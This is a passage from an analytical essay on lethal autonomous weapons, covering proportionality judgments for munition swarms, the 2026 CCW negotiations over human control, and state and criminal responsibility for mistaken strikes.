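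The comparison with mines is imperfect. A contact mine reacts to anything heavy or close enough, while the munitions are designed to recognise their targets. The Department of Defense also excludes mines and unguided munitions from its directive. But a minefield stays in place, so people can mark it and civilians can learn to avoid it. A munition that may attack anywhere in 100 square kilometres cannot be fenced off in this way.

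The number of engagements is another important difference. A homing missile that misidentifies a target makes one mistake, but the twelve munitions share their software and could make the same mistake twelve times before anyone learns of the first. Horowitz and Scharre, in defending existing weapons, acknowledge that a failure could lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets. A CNAS (2016) summary of a later brief by Scharre and a colleague also points to the wide area over which such weapons would be free to choose targets.

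### One proportionality judgment for a whole mission

The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. The commander in the ground example would find it much easier to judge proportionality once for all the strikes, but the ICRC allows only some combining. If several strikes are meant to destroy one larger objective, such as an air-defence system, the commander can consider that wider aim when judging the military advantage of each strike. The whole operation must still be a finite event with defined limits, and strikes that do not share a larger objective need separate judgments.

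Assessing the strikes together can hide one that would be unacceptable on its own. Suppose the commander expects to destroy eight vehicles, and there is a 10% chance that one of them will be beside a bus when it is hit, killing 20 passengers. The expected number of civilian deaths is two, or a quarter of a death per vehicle. A commander might accept this to open a gap in the enemy's air defences. But the actual result would be either no civilian deaths or 20 deaths from a strike that destroys one of the eight vehicles. An operator who saw the bus would almost certainly reject that strike, and the mission would lose very little.

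Any commander who orders an attack under uncertainty has to work with expected harm, so there is nothing wrong with estimating two deaths. But it would be a mistake to treat that estimate as permission for the strike on the vehicle beside the bus, which an operator with a video link could have avoided.

Military advantage also changes during the mission. If four hits are enough to open the gap, the fourth may be worth a great deal and the fifth much less. Munitions that use a fixed value for every vehicle would allow the same risk to civilians for both hits. A rule could lower the value after the fourth hit, but someone would have to decide in advance by how much.

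There is no agreed way to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that conflicting reasons do not always favour one best action, and that this causes difficulties for both tracking and tracing. A system cannot follow the balance of reasons if there is no clear balance. Planners could pick a number of civilian deaths that each vehicle is "worth", but the system would then apply that number to cases they had never seen, with a precision their own judgment lacked.

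One judgment for a whole mission is sound only if the worst permitted strike would be proportionate on its own. The commander has to assume the greatest civilian harm that could reasonably occur and the smallest advantage that a strike might bring. In the naval example, this test is fairly easy to meet over open water, because each missile threatens the ship and few civilians are nearby. In the ground example, it is impossible to meet unless the munitions stay away from the road.

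### Limits that would make the argument work

The ground mission could be much closer to what its commander decided. Suppose the commander reduces the area to 2 by 2 kilometres, well away from the road and any buildings, and the time to 10 minutes. The munitions may attack only vehicles that carry missile launchers or military radars, and must hold fire if they detect people outside. After two strikes, they wait until a person authorises more. Any munition that loses its radio link stops attacking, and any that runs short of fuel flies to a place that someone has confirmed is empty. The planners have also checked that each munition would be acceptable against each permitted vehicle.

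These limits support the four premises. The narrow list of targets makes it more reasonable to treat choosing the rule as choosing its results. The check on every pairing allows for losses and reallocation. The pause after two strikes limits the damage from a software fault or a reaction between opposing systems. The small area and short time reduce their product from 4,000 to 40. The area is also away from the road, so a passing bus no longer matters.

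The ICRC recommends similar limits, and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Norway's delegate suggested the pause for reauthorisation as a practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with its commander's intent. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people can change the surroundings instead of the machine, as when planners give self-driving cars a separate lane. An attacker can rarely change the surroundings in enemy territory, but can choose a time and place with no civilian traffic.

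These limits have a military disadvantage. Searching the original 100 square kilometres in pieces of this size would take 25 missions, or more than four hours if they flew one after another, and the vehicles might move in the meantime. A commander under attack could reasonably find that too slow. The commander could then keep the larger area but have an operator approve each target, as long as the radio link works.

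Limits built into a weapon's software are also more reliable than limits set by orders alone. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. A commander could remove such a restriction much faster than engineers could redesign a weapon.

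### The standards applied to both examples

The table assumes that the warships are in open water, that their captain has switched on automatic mode and that an officer can switch it off.

| Standard | Naval example | Ground example as first planned | Ground example with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: information, action and accountability for each attack | Probably met, if the whole group of missiles counts as one attack | Not met, because each vehicle needs separate consideration | Possibly met, if two strikes close together count as one attack |
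| Horowitz and Scharre: informed decision, enough information, testing and training | Met, if the crew has trained with the mode and its failures | Doubtful, because the commander does not know who will be on the road | Met, if tests included losses and reallocation |
| Tracking: the system responds to the reasons that matter | Met while the tracks are accurate, but not if an airliner has a missile's label | Not met, because the munitions ignore buses and surrenders | Mostly met, if the cameras reliably detect people |
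| Tracing: someone understands the system and accepts being answerable | Met, if the captain understands the rules in force | Met only if the commander understands how the group reallocates | Easier to meet, because there is less to understand |
| ICRC: people control the weapon's effects | Met, if civilians are absent | Not met | Met, if civilians are absent and someone can switch the munitions off |
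| Department of Defense: appropriate human judgment | Probably met | Unclear, because "appropriate" has no clear definition | Probably met |

The naval example meets these standards better than the original ground mission, although its officers have far less time. The captain's rule covers objects that are nearly all missiles, in a place with few civilians, and the attack is over before much can change. With the same equipment and crew, the ships would fail most of these standards if the captain took them into a busy strait under an airline route and set the system to fire at any aircraft that did not answer an identification signal.

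## What states have agreed on human control, and where they disagree

In September 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed on a report about lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report took 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later that month. The report is not binding, but states could use its "elements of an instrument" to write either a treaty or voluntary rules.

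### Whether a network counts as one weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technical components "operating together". Together they must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, causing loss of life, without any intervention by the operator. A single munition that hunts for vehicles clearly fits this description. It is harder to tell which parts of the three warships and their surveillance aircraft would count as the weapon system.

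Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. The legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that under this wording, a component counted as part of a weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair assured delegates that "operating together" means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together in much looser ways. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third platform may fire. These roles may change with the circumstances, so nobody can list the parts of the weapon in advance.

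The delegates of Israel and South Africa welcomed the new phrase for opposite reasons, according to a United Nations transcript of the debate on 1 September. Israel's delegate said it eased concerns that "functionally integrated" was too broad, while South Africa's delegate liked that it covered functions a system carries out as part of a wider set of systems.

In the naval example, each ship can fire without the aircraft, so under the old wording the aircraft, like the weather station, might not have counted as part of the weapon. But when the second ship fires at a missile that only the aircraft has detected, the shot depends entirely on the aircraft. The group's four radars can contribute in 15 combinations, and any of the three ships may fire, which makes 45 possible versions of the weapon. With 20 sensors and 10 launchers, there would be more than ten million.

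Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Sari points out that a distant sensor might now need such a review merely because it could feed data into an attack, and that it is unclear whether states intended this. Reviewing these sensors could create a lot of work for military lawyers.

Nobody can review ten million combinations one by one. A state could instead review the conditions under which the network lets a weapon use a track, such as how accurate the position must be and what evidence of identity must come with it. This would also be more useful than reviewing the interceptor alone, since the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns both began with a wrong identification.

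The words "capable of" extend the description to weapons that people usually control closely. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. An Aegis ship would count even while its officers approve every launch, because it has an automatic mode. This breadth is sensible because a captain can change modes quickly, but it means that readers can tell little from the label about how much people decide in a particular attack.

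### A group that people chose, or a class

Paragraph 25 exempts attacks in which people have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified. The exception does not apply if people set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects belong to it.

Norway's delegate illustrated the difference with "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", which is a group because the tanks are together in one place, even if nobody has singled out each one. Enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield are not a group in this sense, even if an operator chose each of them.

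The commander in the ground example specified a class of targets, so the twelve munitions count as an autonomous weapon. If the commander had instead had a picture of three missile launchers parked in one field and ordered an attack on those three, the exception would apply, even though the munitions would still divide the launchers among themselves and time their dives. This is hard to reconcile with the words "capable of", because the munitions have the same capabilities in both attacks. The chair asked delegates to read the parts of the paragraph together, but a state could still argue that the same munitions are an autonomous weapon in one attack but not the other.

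It is also uncertain whether MBDA's Orchestrike missiles count as an autonomous weapon. If an operator picks a radar, a missile battery and a shelter that stand side by side, the targets form a group. If they are 20 kilometres apart, the missiles are an autonomous weapon on Norway's reading, even though a person chose every target. Israel's delegate said instead that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the specific targets. The chair's example of a formation does not settle the matter. Israel's reading seems better here, because missiles that can only exchange targets on a fixed list can attack only what somebody has checked.

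Delegates also argued about time. Norway, following a suggestion from Brazil, wanted the exception to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. China objected to an early version that required people to determine the moment. Its delegate said that some weapons since the First World War have waited for a target to set them off, so the rule would make the description cover many non-autonomous weapons. Singapore's delegate added that an operator can anticipate circumstances but never determine them, because the weather and the enemy may change. The explanation that the chair finally recorded depends on who chose the group and does not mention time. But a group can change after someone has chosen it, for example if a civilian bus joins the convoy.

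The duty to verify a target still holds when the exception applies. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that attackers must verify the specific person or object they attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher. In a working paper, Sari (2026) divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, establishing the target's legal status and singling out the actual object. People cannot complete the last part until the weapon has found something, so Sari concludes that they cannot fully meet the duty when they switch the weapon on.

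### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

Many states originally wanted the text to require meaningful human control. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Belgium's delegate described even "human judgment and control" as a compromise. In the final session, the chair proposed "control and human judgment", and the adopted report uses that phrase.

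The new word order leaves "human" attached only to "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel's delegate supported the change because the old phrase strongly suggested that people must control a system continuously while it operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that may be needed. Armed forces also control the equipment itself, for instance through limits that engineers build in long before an attack, and a text focused on one moment could overlook those limits.

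Pakistan and Portugal resisted the change. In 2025 Pakistan had distinguished judgment, which means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, from control, which means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Its delegate argued in 2026 that people do both, and that "control" alone could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch likewise recommended linking "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

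Finland's delegate gave grounds for this fear in the same debate, saying that the "self-control of the system" can still abort an attack after people no longer can. A munition that breaks off its attack when it detects a bus is better than one that does not, but a state could now describe that feature as control even if no person is involved.

Still, the two sides are closer than their argument over word order suggests. Britain wants built-in limits to count as control, and Pakistan accepts that people exercise control when they set a weapon's area, duration and targets. China, which is often wary of new restrictions, preferred the original phrase. Norway and Greece also preferred it but were willing to accept the new one, Norway on the condition that the rest of the text kept the substance of human control.

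### The limits that disappeared

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Article 36, a campaign group, told the expert group in 2025 that phrases about human control are an "overarching shorthand" and need specific rules to give them substance. By that standard, the expert group's deletions were more important than the order of the words.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), has the fullest comparison of the adopted report with a draft from June 2026. Most of the June text missing from the adopted report had also been in the December draft.

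| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits use of the weapon | Absent from the adopted report |
| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, with narrow exceptions | Absent from the adopted report |
| Mission parameters | The system cannot change them significantly without a person | Absent from the adopted report |
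| Later changes to a weapon | States should review those that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets | Absent from the adopted report |
| Number of engagements | Users should limit it | Absent from the adopted report |
| Types of targets, duration and area | Users should limit them | Still in the chair's text in the final week, as ways to limit a weapon's effects |
| Military objects only | States should restrict use to these | Absent from the July draft |

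The United States wanted to drop the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, arguing that it repeated the general duty to obey international law. Israel objected that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from available information. Austria's delegate saw no problem with the ban, saying it had long been in the text without objection and matched existing law.

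The American argument is correct but incomplete. A general duty to obey the law covers every specific legal duty, but a specific ban also gives a reviewer a definite question to answer, which is whether anyone can set limits on what the weapon will do. That is probably the most important question for swarms whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of many units.

The June draft also required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons operate. Hankyoreh 21 reports that all of these terms were later removed. Russia, India and Israel complained that words such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied that engineers already use them, and defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey's delegate said it was unrealistic to demand absolute predictability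 from systems that learn. Pakistan's delegate replied that nobody was asking for predictability to be absolute.

Turkey's objection has some force against predictability but very little against traceability. It may be impossible to predict how twelve munitions will divide up their targets, but designers can fairly easily make them record their bids. An investigator could then find out why one attacked a particular vehicle, if the record survives.

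#### Why the number of engagements matters

The Red Cross, Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed its removal. The main argument against the limit was that the words "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway's delegate accepted this but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible.

The commander in the ground example sent twelve munitions that destroy themselves when they attack, so they could make at most twelve attacks. A gun or a reusable drone can attack many more times, and a network may be able to use additional weapons. Suppose the recognition software mistakes a common type of civilian lorry for a missile launcher, and there are 30 of these lorries in the area. Limits on area, duration and target type would allow attacks on all 30, because the software would classify each one as a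 permitted target. A limit of two engagements before someone has to renew permission would stop the attacks after the second lorry.

States also disagreed about the other limits. China supported the phrase "human control" but wanted to keep only the limit on types of targets. It considered limits on duration and area too restrictive. The Red Cross replied to such complaints that the text set no specific area or duration, so armed forces could choose limits that suited the mission.

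The rule on mission parameters caused a more technical dispute. Israel's delegate argued that a system might lawfully update itself within limits that people had already set, and that the rule should forbid only changes that would break the law. Belgium's stricter amendment would have required a person operating the system to approve any change. The Belgian delegate noted that the draft let any human give approval, so a system could propose new parameters and an employee of its manufacturer could accept them. Letting any human approve changes would leave a real gap in a network that spans several units, where the person who receives such a request may know nothing about the attack.

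### Whether people must be able to act after launch

The hardest disagreement is about what people must still be able to do once a weapon is operating. Ireland proposed that, however people exercise control, they must keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that air-defence crews may have only seconds to act, and that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Finland made the related point that every weapon has a point of no return.

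These objections are strong if Ireland's wording means that someone must be able to stop every shot, but Norway read it as covering only the moments when the law requires a judgment. A captain who can switch off the automatic mode when an airliner enters the area satisfies Norway's reading, even if nobody can recall an interceptor that is about to hit. The objections also hardly apply to munitions that circle for 40 minutes.

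Israel went further than Singapore. Its delegate opposed requiring people to determine that the use of a weapon would comply with the law, because this might mean a human decision for each use. Israel wanted the text to require a lawful result and let states decide how to achieve it. This approach allows for new technology, but one attack may turn out to be lawful by luck, and a commander needs to know before launch whether the next one will be lawful too.

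The American delegate suggested a middle course that would always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm. Armed forces would also take measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel" an engagement, but only to the extent feasible. The United States wanted the same qualifier for deactivation, which would require a weapon to become harmless when it no longer served the military purpose for which it was activated. It borrowed this wording from the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines.

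The law of war already uses the term "feasible", but it could work badly here because a weapon's designer partly determines what is feasible. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone without a radio, such as the later version of Russia's V2U. If feasibility depends on the weapon in use, a state could reduce its duties by leaving out the radio. The rule would work better if it also took into account whether the attacker could feasibly have used a weapon with a radio. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A diligent commander may still have no means of restraining the weapon.

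Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control do not require constant direct human control. It also recorded its view that one of the report's measures allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a person has already authorised. On this reading, a state could accept the whole report and still rely largely on preset rules.

### Existing law or new law

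Russia, the United States and Israel argue that existing law is sufficient. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that human control is important for complying with that law, but that each state should choose its own forms of control. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

Autonomous weapons might perform better than people in some cases, for instance if a munition identifies vehicles more accurately than a tired crew. This is a reason to permit the weapons that can be shown to do better, but not to drop the requirements to test and understand them. Existing law also does not settle how states should apply it to machines, and the disagreements described above are mostly about this.

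Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it attached detailed conditions to its consent. Its delegate said that "must" in the report reflects only duties a state already has. Turkey would carry out legal reviews according to its own obligations and would not regard the report as a basis for a binding treaty. It also rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data. In a network that links ships from several countries, allies could therefore review the same sensor under different rules, or only one of them might review it.

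The United States already sets its own limits on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), Pentagon Directive 3000.09 then required these weapons to complete engagements within a time consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that could not do so had to stop or ask an operator for further input. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023 and kept its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2022 requirement resembles the renewed permission that Norway wanted, so the United States objects less to such limits than to making them international obligations. The Pentagon has the flexibility to revise a directive by itself, so the directive gives other countries little assurance.

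Austria wants a treaty partly for that reason. Its delegate warned that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Austria also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. China took a middle position at the preparatory meeting. It supported developing rules further within the CCW and a new mandate that everyone could accept.

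Ukraine uses drones with autonomous functions every day, yet it supported the detailed measures and opposed removing the explanation of control, so exposure to war does not fully explain a state's position. Ukraine's delegate warned that some actors could exploit the lack of a definition to break the law.

The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces or armed groups might use them. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Both additions would rule out the quadcopters in Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test but not the munitions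 in the ground example, which look for air-defence vehicles.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants the text to become binding law. In March 2026 it pointed out that the draft listed weapons reviews among the things states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations, although Additional Protocol I already requires them (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Such soft wording can make an existing duty look optional. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

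### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 were ready, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them, just over half.

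A majority was not enough. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Accounts differ on who prevented a mandate for a treaty. JURIST attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes it mainly to Russia, drawing on reports by Politico and NPR. In that account, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and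 Israel had also resisted binding rules.

The two accounts are compatible because they partly describe different things. Russia seems to have obstructed the conference's formal work the most, while several states opposed a binding result. If the diplomats are right, at least seven states opposed it, and any of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule. A change in Russia's position alone would therefore probably not have produced a treaty mandate.

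States on the other side also wanted different things. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the push for a binding protocol. France proposed a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of the strongest supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

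Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, because the group must now work on an instrument rather than only formulate elements of one. But the group will still decide by consensus, so the states that got limits removed in September can try to keep them out again.

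### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority even if a few states object. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes in favour of Resolution L.41, which called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". During the Review Conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The count of 98 probably better indicates how many states might join a treaty, because states can vote for a resolution that commits them to very little.

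General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but supporters could use such a majority to start treaty talks outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia argues that using another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could restore the limits dropped in the expert group, including one on the number of engagements. However, it would not bind states that stayed out, probably including several of those furthest ahead with the technology.

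Such a split would be especially awkward for states that share networks. Australian and Japanese ships have versions of the American CEC system. Suppose Australia joined a treaty and the United States did not. An American ship in automatic mode then fires at a track from an Australian ship's radar. If the radar and the interceptor are "operating together", the Australian ship may be part of an autonomous weapon that its government has promised not to use.

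## Who is legally responsible when coordinated weapons hit the wrong target

The expert group will not start work on a new instrument until 2027, so a court judging a mistaken strike would have to use existing law. Suppose in the ground example an allied country's sensor crew labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. One munition relays the label to the group. A second marks the target as confirmed using the crew's data rather than its own camera. A third is assigned the target, dives and kills the driver.

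Four parties contributed to the strike. The commander authorised the mission. An officer gave missile launchers the highest priority and required two matching reports before any strike, believing that the reports would come from two separate observations. The allied crew supplied the wrong label. A developer wrote the software that counted a repeated report as a second one. None of them knew that the vehicle was civilian.

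### The state that launched the munitions

A state is responsible for a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this test in 2001, in articles that courts largely treat as existing law.

Attributing the strike to a state is the easy part, because armed forces are an organ of the state and their conduct counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for the acts of everyone in its armed forces. Although the munition is not a person, a commander launched it, and the launch was an act of the state whatever the software did next. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS likewise states that the law of war imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The state would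 have a serious argument against attribution only if someone else had taken control of the munition, for example by hacking it.

Establishing a breach is harder because lawyers disagree about honest mistakes. Some think a state breaches the duty of distinction whenever it attacks a civilian, however reasonable the mistake. Others, including many military lawyers, think there is no breach if the attacker reasonably believed the target was military. Britain declared when it ratified the protocol that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The second view fits better with the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, which implies that an attacker can do all that and still be wrong.

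Even on that view, the state probably breached its duty to verify in the lorry case. The second report was only a copy of the first, so the officer's safeguard achieved nothing. A real check was feasible, because the second munition could have used its own camera while it circled. The software could also have recorded where each report came from and counted each source only once.

A state can be legally responsible even if no single person is found guilty. The testers may have known that the software counted copies, while the officer assumed that it did not and the commander never asked. Each might have a reasonable excuse, but a court could still find that the state as a whole did less than was feasible.

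Proof may be the larger obstacle, since the attacking state holds most of the records. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands was liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, largely because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. If other courts took this approach, a state whose munitions did not log the reports they sent would find it harder to defend a strike.

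A state that has breached the law owes full reparation, which usually means compensation. But the driver's family normally cannot bring an international claim themselves. Their government has to bring it for them, and the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

### How blame divides in a coalition

The ally is responsible for its own sensor crew, and the attacking state for its own commander. If the ally had placed the crew fully at the attacking state's disposal, the crew's conduct would count as the attacking state's. Coalition members rarely do this, and usually keep command of their own people.

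A state can also be responsible for helping another to break the law, but only if it knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful. The allied crew believed the lorry was a launcher, so the ally did not knowingly help with an unlawful attack. A claim against the ally would have to concern its own duties. The duty to verify targets falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so it may not cover a crew that only reports what it sees. The protocol's more general duty to take constant care to spare civilians is a better basis for a claim because it applies to military operations as a whole.

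Both states may have contributed to the death without either breaching the law. The attacking state might argue that it reasonably relied on a trusted ally's label, and the ally might argue that it attacked nobody. The first argument is weak if the attacking state never asked how often the ally's labels were wrong, or if it could feasibly have checked this one. A coalition could close most of this gap in responsibility by agreeing in advance which state must verify a target before a shared track leads to a strike.

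If both states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the driver's state can claim against either, but cannot recover more than the full loss. The two responsible states can then agree how to divide the compensation between themselves.

A similar mistake happened during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. The CIA wrongly located a Yugoslav military supply agency at the site of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and an American bomber struck the embassy, killing three people. Officials had checked the site against several databases, but none had the embassy's correct location, so the checks were little more useful than the second munition's confirmation. The United States, not NATO, paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and later $28 million for the building. When an alliance shares information, the state whose weapon hits the target is likely to face the first demand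 for payment.

### Intent and knowledge in war crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians not taking direct part in the fighting. Article 30 generally requires that the accused acted with *intent* and *knowledge*. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They have knowledge of a fact, such as that a vehicle is civilian, if they are aware of it.

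None of the four parties meets this standard. The commander and the officer meant to destroy air-defence vehicles, the crew believed the label, and the developer probably did not know about the mission. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, so even a careless one can be a defence.

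By contrast, a crew member who knew that the lorry was civilian and labelled it a launcher anyway would have used the network to attack a civilian, and it would hardly matter that another country owned the weapon. A developer who helped others commit the crime would be guilty under the statute's rule on assistance only if the developer meant the help to facilitate it.

#### Whether recklessness is enough

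*Recklessness* means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. In 2014, the ICC's appeals judges held in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga that the general rule requires a person to foresee a result as virtually certain, which excludes recklessness. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held in 2003 that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I also uses "wilfully", so a national court that applies the protocol could follow the tribunal.

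The commander's case could depend on whether the court accepts recklessness. Suppose the commander had read a test report showing that the network wrongly labelled one target in 20. If the errors were independent, twelve strikes would have a 46% chance of hitting at least one wrong target. That is far from virtual certainty, so the ICC would acquit. A court that accepted recklessness might convict if the commander knew the figure and ordered the attack beside a civilian road without further checks.

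With 100 strikes, the chance of hitting at least one wrong target rises to more than 99%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew the network would hit the wrong vehicle somewhere. But a general who orders months of shelling can also be nearly certain that some shells will hit the wrong place. Judges would more likely ask what the commander knew about a particular attack. A commander's knowledge of the system's error rate is good evidence of carelessness about civilians but weak evidence of intent to attack them.

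The commander's knowledge can also change during the mission. If video of the first strike shows a burning civilian lorry, and the commander then lets the other munitions attack the same type of vehicle, the commander will find it very hard to claim an honest mistake. A commander who can see the results therefore faces a greater risk of criminal liability than one who cannot. A state could reduce that risk by using munitions that don't send back video, but this would make its failure to take precautions more obvious.

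#### What happened after real mistakes

A committee set up by the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reviewed the Belgrade bombing. It concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, since another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. The committee's reasoning would probably also protect the commander in the lorry case.

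In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building. US military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, and none were criminally charged.

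Kunduz shows that a military can acknowledge a breach of the law of war without prosecuting anyone for a war crime. Software did not create this difference, since people made most of the errors. National military law can still punish negligence or failure to carry out a duty. The officer who never tested the two-report rule is more likely to face that kind of punishment than a trial at the ICC.

The ICC would probably not take the case anyway. It concentrates on grave crimes, especially those that form part of a plan or policy, and a strike on a single lorry would rarely qualify. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members, although the court can sometimes try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

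### Command responsibility without a human subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make commanders guilty of crimes that their forces commit. The commander must have had effective control over those forces and have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them for investigation. That a commander "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, so the article might seem to fit a commander who did not ask how the munitions confirmed a target.

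Command responsibility fits these cases badly because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and a munition cannot form an intention to attack civilians. If no person committed a war crime, the commander had no crime to prevent. The duty to punish makes no sense for software either. Engineers can correct or withdraw it, but this does not hold anyone to account.

A criminal court cannot rewrite the Rome Statute's article on command responsibility to cover machines, though a prosecutor could argue, with some moral force, that commanders control a munition more completely than they control any soldier and should therefore be at least as responsible for it. The Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

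Article 28 still applies when the subordinate is a person. If the priority officer knew that the lorries were civilian and added them to the target list anyway, the officer could be guilty of a war crime. A commander who should have known what the officer was doing and did nothing could be guilty under Article 28. The allied crew is a harder case because it takes orders from its own country, so the commander probably lacks effective control over it.

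### Civil claims and Iran Air 655

The driver's family might prefer to sue for damages, which would not require them to prove a crime. Their main obstacle is *immunity*, which bars courts from hearing certain claims against a state or its officials.

The best-known American case is *Koohi v. United States*. The cruiser Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking the airliner for an attacking aircraft. Relatives of some of the victims sued the US government for negligence, and several companies over alleged defects in the ship's Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims.

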